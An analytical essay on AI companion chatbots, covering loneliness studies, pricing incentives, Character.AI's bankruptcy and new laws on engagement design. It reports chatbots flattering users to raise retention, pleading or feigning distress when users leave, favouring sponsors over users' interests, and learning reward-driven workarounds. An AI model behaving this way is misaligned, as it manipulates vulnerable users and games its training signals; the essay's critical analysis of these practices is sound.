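In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, published after the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, senior researcher Diyi Yang says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish that using the chatbot made people lonelier. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to seek companionship from the app and to disclose more to it. Of the most revealing conversations, 61 percent involved emotional distress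 and 18 percent suicidal thoughts. People in that state would report low well-being whether or not the chatbot had made it worse, and Zhang and colleagues list reverse causation among the study's limits.

Following the same people over time helps to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased that use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

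The second of these results appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and that social use included asking for advice on life decisions. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

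A two-year study led by Aalto University in Finland suggests that companions can comfort people at first and later draw them away from human relationships, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers relied partly on social-media data about people who had chosen to use a companion, so self-selection into heavy use is a problem here too. Aalto University called the effects "highly context dependent".

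### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Addiction normally means that someone keeps using a thing despite serious harm and can't stop. Some people describe their chatbot use in similar terms. Character.AI users told Zhang and colleagues about excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people, though many also said they felt less lonely and were in a better mood.

The trials offer less support for calling people dependent. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average scores after the first week were 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both near the minimum of 1. Kirk and colleagues point out that a larger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off and produced less attachment than a milder version. They also measured no case of people continuing to use a chatbot despite harm to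 their health.

They propose displacement as a better description, meaning that chatbot use crowds out sleep, exercise or time with friends. Their experiment provides little direct evidence of that either, since ten minutes a day displaces very little and participants' social health did not suffer. None of these trials tested whether people could cut back when they wanted to. Allcott and colleagues tested this for phones by paying people to use them less and by offering time limits, and the same design would work for a companion app.

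### Which users and which replies

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had larger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Fang and colleagues did find higher dependence among people who had used companion chatbots before, trusted ChatGPT more or thought of it as a friend. These are correlations, and trust or friendship could as easily result from dependence as cause it.

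The trials provide little evidence about rare and severe harm. If one user in a thousand had a mental-health crisis in a given month, a trial with 2,028 people would include about two such users, too few to link the crises to any version of the chatbot. The trials also recruited only adults. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that constant approval may matter most in adolescence, when people learn from others' reactions how to apologise, disagree and repair a friendship. Their argument is reasonable, but they present no data on adolescents who use chatbots.

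Among adults, the experimental evidence of harm is more about what a chatbot writes than how long people talk to it. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily it agreed, but each study kept the same schedule for all its participants. No trial has randomly assigned people to much heavier use or charged them for it. Charging by the minute could therefore cause this kind of harm by favouring warmer or more flattering replies, as could any other source of revenue that favours them.

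Companies that tune for engagement may already be close to the most habit-forming level of warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people found the chatbot most engaging, grew most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future when the vector was at half strength (0.5). The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased over that period. The median model from 2025 was equivalent to a setting of 0.28. A company that kept raising the warmth for as long as users found its chatbot more engaging would stop at about 0.5, where attachment is also strongest.

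## Do subscriptions, advertising or payment per result change the incentive?

A company could make its chatbot that warm whatever it charges for, but the way it charges affects how much it gains from one more message or another month with the same customer. A flat subscription rewards only the extra month, while advertising can pay for both. Suppliers that charge businesses by the amount of text earn from each additional sentence. Customer-service vendors that charge per solved problem earn most by closing the conversation quickly.

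### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to consumers by monthly subscription. Three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It wrote that "less time in the product" is often "a sign it worked". It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and hoped those it helped would subscribe "for the long haul".

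The New York Times gave a less comfortable account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial at first because researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure, according to the Khaleej Times copy of the article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

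OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the April update. One, called HH internally, did best in A/B tests because users returned more often, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times report. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Executives had seen another sign of trouble in March. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that Sam Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails that month from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

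| What OpenAI published in August 2025 | What the Times reported about April 2025 |
|---|---|
| It does not measure success by time spent or clicks | Staff tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month |
| People returning shows that ChatGPT is useful | The version that people returned to most was the one the tone team thought sycophantic |
| An update made the model too agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back | The tone team had objected before the release, and managers overruled it |

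The two accounts are consistent on time spent. A company can ignore minutes entirely and still choose a flattering model, because people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them. The accounts conflict over what return visits show. OpenAI treats them as a sign that the chatbot is useful, but in HH's case users seem to have returned partly because the model flattered them.

This is the best evidence that the retention motive can favour sycophancy in a real product sold by subscription, but the summaries don't include the size of the difference in return rates. Many of ChatGPT's users also paid nothing, so managers may have been thinking about growth rather than renewals. OpenAI may have changed its practice after the rollback, though its August statement still listed daily, weekly and monthly returns among the measures it tracks.

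A company that charges a flat fee loses little money by promising not to maximise the time users spend, because shorter conversations reduce its computing costs, as in the profit model. The promise costs the company more once it sells advertising.

### Advertisements arrive in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States. Free users and subscribers to Go, a new $8-a-month plan, would see them, but Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers would not (Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). The company promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

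In *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, Reece (2026) quoted these principles and replied that a company making money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI had a decent chance of keeping the first two promises in the short term, but the promise about time spent looked harder to keep. Both are predictions made before the test began.

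In March, OpenAI reported that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that few people dismissed the advertisements and that their relevance was improving. It planned to expand the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI can use these measures to judge whether people tolerate the advertisements, but not to detect a gradual change in ChatGPT's replies that made conversations longer.

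Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argued the opposite in February 2026, when it said that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It said that even advertisements kept separate from the replies would give the company a reason to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. The argument about time is sound, but subscriptions, which Anthropic sells, also reward frequent returns, so giving up advertising removes only part of the incentive. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to contrast itself with its largest rival.

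Advertising's reward for long conversations depends on what advertisers will pay for. Income from a visit is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by the price of each. Suppose, with invented prices, that a shoe company pays 5 cents to appear beside one question about running shoes, while an advertisement inside a romantic roleplay earns a tenth of a cent. The roleplay would need fifty advertisements to earn as much as the one question. At those prices, a chatbot company would do better to attract people who are about to buy something than to keep lonely people talking. Advertisers can also buy space outside chats. Rijo reports that EMARKETER, a research firm, expects more than 80 percent of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to placements next to AI content rather than inside chats.

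Advertising creates a separate conflict of interest over what the chatbot recommends. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested language models in situations where a sponsor's interests conflicted with the user's. Most of the models favoured the sponsor in at least some of these situations, for example by recommending a sponsored product that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. This is a serious problem for shoppers, but it adds little evidence that advertising prolongs conversations, because a chatbot can give biased advice in a single short reply.

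### Character.AI's two hours a day

Attention can be hard to turn into money. Character.AI told a US bankruptcy court in October 2026 that its active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. The company had filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October, listing assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

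Estimates of Character.AI's user numbers differ. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put the figure at 20 million a month in February 2025, and reports were still using it in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reported that the chief executive, Colin Adams, gave a figure of about 12 million in a sworn declaration. The app may have lost users because, from October 2025, it restricted and then ended open-ended chats for people under 18. The sworn figure is safer to use in calculations.

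The table combines Adams's figures for August 2026 with the $56.1 million the company spent on computing from January through August, a figure from PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

| Character.AI, per month | Total | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising revenue | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
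| Computing (eight-month average) | $7.0 million | 58 cents |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | 67–75 cents |

The average user brought in 44 cents a month and cost 58 cents in computing, before staff and legal costs. About 280,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each would bring in $2.8 million. They would make up 2.3 percent of monthly users, which fits the estimate that under 5 percent of companion app users pay.

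If everyone had talked for twice as long, doubling both advertising revenue and computing costs without adding subscribers, Character.AI would have taken in another $2.5 million a month and spent another $7 million. To cover the difference, it would have needed about 450,000 new subscribers, when it had only about 280,000. Some of the computing may not have been for conversation, which would make the extra cost smaller. Even so, the company probably lost money on an additional hour of free chat.

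By contrast, a new subscriber was worth as much as 47 free users, who each brought in about 21 cents a month from advertisements. The company therefore had a much stronger reason to make people want to subscribe than to lengthen the conversations of people who never would.

Character.ai's revenue was growing before it went bankrupt. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million a month in January 2024. Advertising, introduced in mid-2025, grew fivefold in thirteen months, and in March 2026 the company signed a new revenue-sharing deal with an advertising provider. Advertising did not prevent the bankruptcy, and Koebler (2026) argued in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that making the product worse to save money had failed too.

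### Why the company failed

Accounts of the bankruptcy's cause differ in emphasis. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company attributed its collapse to high development costs. The figures for computing support Koebler's reading of the filings, which is that legal costs contributed but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

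Litigation mattered most when Character.AI looked for a buyer or investor to rescue it. Families had sued, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In January 2026 Kentucky brought the first chatbot harm case by a US state (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)), and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. An investment bank hired in August 2025 approached about 28 possible buyers and investors. They consistently said that the product and its engaged users impressed them but that "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The search produced one proposal, which the company could not use.

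These costs belong in the calculation of what attention is worth. If some of the conversations that held people longest also led to lawsuits, the company paid for them years later, after any A/B test had ended. But the lawsuits are allegations about a small number of users, so they can't show that long conversations in general were a liability.

The bankruptcy also doesn't rule out a motive for Character.AI to pursue engagement, because growth in use could bring the company money before users paid for anything. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, about 140 times a year's subscription revenue at the following January's rate. Investors were betting on its technology and on how many people might use it in future. In August 2024, Google paid roughly $2.7 billion to license the technology and rehire the founders. A start-up can be rewarded for years for attention that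 its customers never pay for, and its price list wouldn't show this.

The auction ended somewhat better than the search for buyers had gone. On 2 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, about six months' revenue at August's rate, and Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property for $20 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the app running, and adult users' characters and chat histories will move with it. The new owner will face the same choice between cutting computing, showing more advertisements and persuading more people to subscribe.

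Other companion apps may be doing better financially. Their combined mobile revenue reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, PYMNTS reports. An app with a smaller model or a higher share of subscribers could make a profit from the same two hours a day.

### Charging businesses for each token

Companies that rent out language models to other businesses usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. As with charging by the minute, the supplier earns more from longer replies, even when the person in the conversation pays a flat fee or nothing. If the price were $10 per million tokens, a business that sends a million replies a month would pay $4,000 for replies averaging 400 tokens and $6,000 for replies averaging 600. The supplier could earn the extra $2,000 by training the model to write longer replies.

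The supplier also counts the tokens, and the same text can divide into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "conversation" as a single token, or as "con", "vers" and "ation". The customer sees only the word, so a dishonest supplier could report three tokens where the model produced one and charge three times as much. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem and shows that charging by the character removes the reward for this misreporting, because the number of characters stays the same however the text divides.

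Charging by the character doesn't remove the incentive to pad, because a reply twice as long has about twice as many characters and still earns the supplier more. Padding is harder to spot in models that write out their reasoning before answering, since customers often pay for reasoning they can't read in full.

Two things work against the incentive to produce long replies. Business customers can compare suppliers by the cost of a finished task, and a wordy model will do badly in that comparison. A companion app that rents a model and sells flat subscriptions pays for each extra token, so although its supplier gains from long replies, the app has reason to use the system prompt, which it writes, to tell the model to be brief. The theory shows that suppliers could profit from longer or misreported output, but it doesn't show that they have trained models to produce it. It also concerns long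 replies rather than emotional attachment, so it applies more to an accounting tool than to a companion chatbot.

### Paying for solved problems

Payment per result gives vendors an incentive to shorten conversations rather than prolong them. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its bot Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation the bot resolved. Under this pricing, a longer conversation raises the vendor's computing costs but not its revenue.

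It is hard to decide what counts as resolved, because some customers say that the answer helped but many just stop writing. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help, although people also leave because they have given up.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor charges $1 per resolution and counts a customer's silence as success. An abrupt bot handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 500 problems, 200 customers leave in frustration, and the other 300 ask for a human, so the vendor bills $700. A more patient bot also solves 60 of the 200 frustrating cases and passes the remaining 140 to a human. The vendor then bills only $560, even though the bot solved 60 more problems.

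The business paying for the chatbot can correct this because it has records of which customers came back. If the contract rules out payment when a customer returns with the same problem within a week, and 150 of the 200 frustrated customers return, the abrupt bot earns $550 and the patient one earns slightly more. A person paying for their own companion chatbot has no such records and usually has nobody to audit the service.

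If success is badly defined, training could teach a chatbot bad habits. Meta's assistant, trained to earn heart reactions from users, learned to say goodbye too early. A service bot trained to treat a customer's silence as success could easily learn to give replies that discourage follow-up questions.

Payment per result suits refunds and lost passwords better than companionship. Someone who talks to a character for pleasure has no problem to resolve, and no vendor could measure from the transcript whether a chatbot had resolved a user's loneliness.

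### Different prices, similar signals

None of the companies that have disclosed the most about their signals charged users by the minute.

| Company and product | How it earned money | Signals it used to train, select or release models |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's companion app | Subscriptions, with a message cap for free users | Whether the user kept writing; whether the user regenerated the reply |
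| Meta's AI characters | Free to use, inside apps that sell advertising | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply; use in A/B tests |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT in spring 2025 | Subscriptions, with a free tier | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down; choices between replies; how often people returned |

Three products with different sources of funding all relied on some mix of approval and continued use. With so few companies, the comparison can't rule out an effect of price. It also lacks the most important case, because no company that charges by the minute has published its training signals. But a flat fee did not stop Chai from selecting for longer conversations, or OpenAI from choosing a version partly because people came back to it.

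One likely reason is that income makes a poor training signal. A subscriber who sends 20 messages a day produces about 600 records a month of whether they answered the chatbot's last reply, but only one record of whether they renewed. Engineers can't tell from the renewal which of the 600 replies helped. Companies therefore train on the data they can log quickly and in bulk, which is much the same for every chatbot.

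Pricing is a better guide to which safeguards a company can afford. In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long sessions. When a subscriber takes a break, OpenAI saves the cost of the next reply. Forever Voices charged a dollar a minute for CarynAI, so when the chatbot wound down a conversation after an hour, the company lost a dollar for every extra minute the user would have stayed.

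## What do laws require of chatbots built to hold attention?

A company that charges by the minute loses income when it brings a conversation to a close, so it might not do this unless a law requires it. New York, California and China already require companion apps to interrupt very long conversations with a notice, at least for some users. Washington and Oregon will do the same from 1 January 2027, and will also restrict what a chatbot may write to keep a child attached to it.

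| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Length of use, through notices to everyone |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Length of use, through break reminders to known minors; sexual and self-harm replies |
| China, measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Replies that induce dependence; length of use, through reminders to everyone and time limits for minors |
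| Washington, HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Manipulative replies to minors, including some appeals for money; length of use, through notices |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Manipulative replies and rewards to minors; length of use, through break reminders |
| California, laws of September 2026 | Signed by the governor | Length of children's sessions |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm |

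SB 243 and the New York, Washington and Oregon laws regulate a chatbot's replies and the time users spend with it, but leave the company free to choose its price, metric and reward model. They don't limit charging by the minute or message, or training a model to prolong conversations. Published summaries of the Chinese measures mention no such limits either. Unlike the 900-number rule, the four state laws don't require a company to state its price before a conversation starts.

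### The ban that California dropped

An earlier draft of SB 243 came closer to regulating engagement metrics. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) shows that the bill first required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators later extended this requirement to adults, and it was still in the bill in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025).

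Unpredictable rewards work like a slot machine, where any pull might pay out. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (AI News, 2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, lists the equivalents in companion apps: special messages, memories and storylines, and the chance to unlock rare responses or new personalities.

Amendments on 4 September 2025 removed the whole clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) notes that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but gives no reason. Josh Becker, a co-author of the bill, came closest to explaining the removal when he told TechCrunch that the bill avoided demands that were "technically not feasible or just a lot of paperwork for nothing", but he was talking about the bill as a whole. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had argued that the clause violated free speech,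 and technology companies had lobbied hard, according to Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025). Either the free-speech argument or the lobbying could have been decisive.

The campaign group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support three days after the amendments. Its letter, *SB 243 Remove Support* (Haworth, 2025), listed the four changes the group considered worst, including the loss of independent audits and weaker notices to users, but not the deletion of the ban on rewards.

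The clause would have been hard to apply, because a ban on encouraging higher "response rates" could cover any reply that ends with a question, including the one Peng and colleagues' chatbot learned to ask about a user's bad day. But it would also have given a court some reason to look at how a company chose its replies. A company such as Chai, which selected replies by whether users kept writing, would have had trouble arguing that it did not encourage them to. The audits might have revealed such choices. Under the final law, companies report only on suicide and self-harm, starting in July 2027.

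### Notices and break reminders

New York requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) does not require the opening notice more than once a day. The law applies to adults and children. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

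The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives adults less protection. A company must tell them that they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 or their actual losses, but the Assembly committee noted that they would have to show real harm, such as a worsened mental-health condition, and not just a missing notice.

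Suppose a 16-year-old, whose age the company knows, talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes without stopping. California and Oregon would not require a break reminder, because theirs is due at three hours, and New York would require only the opening notice. Washington would require a notice at the start and after each of the first two hours. China requires a break reminder after two hours. The average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day on the app, which is too little to trigger a three-hour reminder even in one sitting. At Just Like Me's price of $1.99 a minute, a three-hour call would cost $358.

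SB 243 also doesn't define how long a pause has to be before a new conversation begins. If closing the app for five minutes restarts the timer, someone could talk all evening without a reminder.

### Whether the interruptions work

New York's governor described the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state legislator Alex Bores accepted that users already know they are talking to an AI. But he argued that they start treating it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

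Studies offer little evidence that labeling a chatbot as an AI is enough. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written a reply and others that an AI had, flattery affected both groups about equally. One of the young women Chen and Hiniker interviewed knew that her AI companion wasn't real but was still frightened when it threatened suicide. Neither study tested a notice that appears after hours of conversation, which might work by giving people a moment to check the time.

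The best comparison for break reminders is the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, which cut use by 16 percent. People chose those limits themselves and mostly couldn't override them, so a reminder that the law imposes on everyone and that users can dismiss would probably have a smaller effect. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to reminders after one, two or three hours, then comparing how long they stayed and whether those who wanted to cut back managed to.

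A chatbot's next reply can also undo the effect of a reminder. If a teenager in California sees the reminder and types "goodnight", SB 243 doesn't stop the companion chatbot from answering that it will be lonely, or that it has one more thing to tell them.

### Washington's and Oregon's lists

Washington and Oregon closed part of that gap in March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) calls Washington's law the most prescriptive of the three on engagement design and California's the most limited.

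The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which it defines as those that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The rule protects users the company knows to be minors, and all users of chatbots directed at minors. It lists eight examples:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
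- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
- replies designed to isolate the user from family and friends or make them rely only on the chatbot
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user needs to return often
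- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

Several of these match behaviour that researchers and reporters have documented. Noé Campo's automated email, which includes "I miss you", would count as a prompt to return for companionship if Seewa AI sent it to a child in Washington. The ban on imitating romance covers the kind of message that preceded the longest conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs.

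The last example comes closest to regulating price, but it covers only how a company asks for money. A character that begs a child to buy more minutes so they can stay together would break the rule. A plain message that the child's credits have run out probably wouldn't, even if the character had started an argument that used them up.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) revives part of the clause that California deleted. When a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from delivering rewards or affirmations, predictable or not, "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" the user spends with it. Oregon also bars unsolicited messages of distress or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a minor tries to leave. Like California, it requires break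 reminders every three hours. A successful plaintiff can get at least $1,000 for each violation.

Both laws clearly cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say, which kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The hint doesn't express distress or appeal to guilt. A Washington court could treat it as a statement designed to discourage breaks, and an Oregon court might call it a reward meant to maximise time, but a company could contest either reading.

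That uncertainty matters because a model trained to avoid one tactic may learn another. When Williams and colleagues filtered false booking claims out of their training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. Similarly, a company that filtered out pleas but still rewarded its model for keeping people talking could end up with a model that hints more.

Parts of the laws also depend on intent. Oregon's rule on rewards requires a purpose, and Washington's example about praise requires that someone "designed" it to create attachment or prolong use. If a reward model learned from users' ratings that praise scores well, the company could argue that nobody designed the praise. Washington's general definition depends on what a technique causes, which may make that defence harder. Internal records could also establish a purpose. Chai published that it used conversation length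 to select models, and a plaintiff's lawyer could ask any company for the metrics it used in its A/B tests.

### Children's sessions in California

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it also targeted "addictive engagement". Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom feared its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect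 kids*.

In September 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A limit affects time-based revenue more directly than a reminder does, because a company can't sell minutes beyond it. But a limit doesn't change what the chatbot learns to do within the permitted time. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, companies still competed for the remaining minutes by making their services more addictive.

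### China's rule against excessive catering

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Officials had become increasingly concerned about dependence. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk, and Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.AI case (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

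Article 8 bars "excessively catering to users" where this makes them addicted or emotionally dependent, or harms their relationships with other people, according to Just Security. Companies must also build in warnings about overdependence and remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They must give minors a special mode with time limits and alerts to guardians, and can't offer them virtual partners or relatives.

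This rule comes closer than the others to banning sycophancy, and it protects adults as well as children. As Just Security describes it, the rule judges catering by its effects, so a company that trained on users' approval could break it without meaning to. But proving a violation could be difficult. In the trials of Kirk and colleagues and of Ibrahim and colleagues, the average effects of warmth and flattery were so small that only large randomised groups could reveal them. A regulator looking at one user's chats would struggle to show that catering, rather than loneliness, had caused the dependence.

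Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. Officials could use these assessments to ask which signals a company trains on. The American state laws don't give anyone a routine way to learn this.

### Federal and European rules

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks that chatbots pose to children, and ordered several AI companies to explain how they monetise user engagement. The answers could show how a company's income is connected to its metrics, which price lists and privacy policies can't show. But an inquiry of this kind only gathers information and doesn't limit what companies charge for or train on.

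U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Adults could still pay by the minute for a chatbot trained to keep them talking. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies to adults and covers unintended effects. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if their aim or effect is to substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that talked someone out of seeking medical help might meet that test. Keeping someone in a chat for another 82 seconds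 after they said goodbye almost certainly wouldn't, and it is unclear whether months of such delays would add up to significant harm.

The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with addictive design more directly. It could cover engagement features that fall short of the AI Act's threshold, but it is not yet law.

British law has a wider gap. The Online Safety Act can apply when a chatbot encourages self-harm or shows pornography to a child. Designs that make a chatbot sycophantic, manipulative or addictive are not illegal, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in June 2026. The government was then considering age limits and curbs on addictive design. In a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, 17 percent of British 18- to 24-year-olds said they had felt dependent on an AI companion. The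 institute wants regulators to ban features that make money from dependence, such as paid "relationship upgrades". Such a ban would regulate what companies charge for, which none of the American state laws does.

### Free speech and the courts

In the United States, the weakest rules may be the most likely to survive a court challenge. The Assembly committee expected courts to uphold a required notice that a chatbot isn't human, because the statement is factual and uncontroversial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a ban on encouraging engagement would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify "preventing all users, especially adults" from using chatbots in this way.

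Washington and Oregon partly answered that objection by applying their manipulation rules only to minors and describing specific kinds of reply. A rule about billing might raise fewer free-speech problems because it would restrict how a company charges rather than what its chatbot says.

Courts have only begun to consider whether chatbot companies can be held liable for designing for engagement. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide go forward. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product-liability claims about the app's design. The case has since settled, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for addictive design in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, but that case concerned social media.

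### Vague definitions, adults and small apps

A rule's effect also depends on which products it covers. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet "a user's social needs". TechNet, an industry group, argued that this definition was broad enough to cover general assistants, and asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview meets such a need, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). That breadth has a purpose, because many people form attachments to general assistants.

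New York's definition is narrower. As Rijo summarises it, a companion must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon uses a similar test. A company could try to avoid both laws by removing the unprompted questions while keeping the flattery and the per-minute charge.

The objection about paternalism has some force for adults. Month-long trials found small or no average effects on their wellbeing, and many people value the company. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that the new bills "seek to regulate loneliness". But self-control is part of the problem, and most of Allcott and colleagues' participants chose to restrict their own phone use when they could. A law could require companion apps to offer similar limits without deciding for adults how long they should talk.

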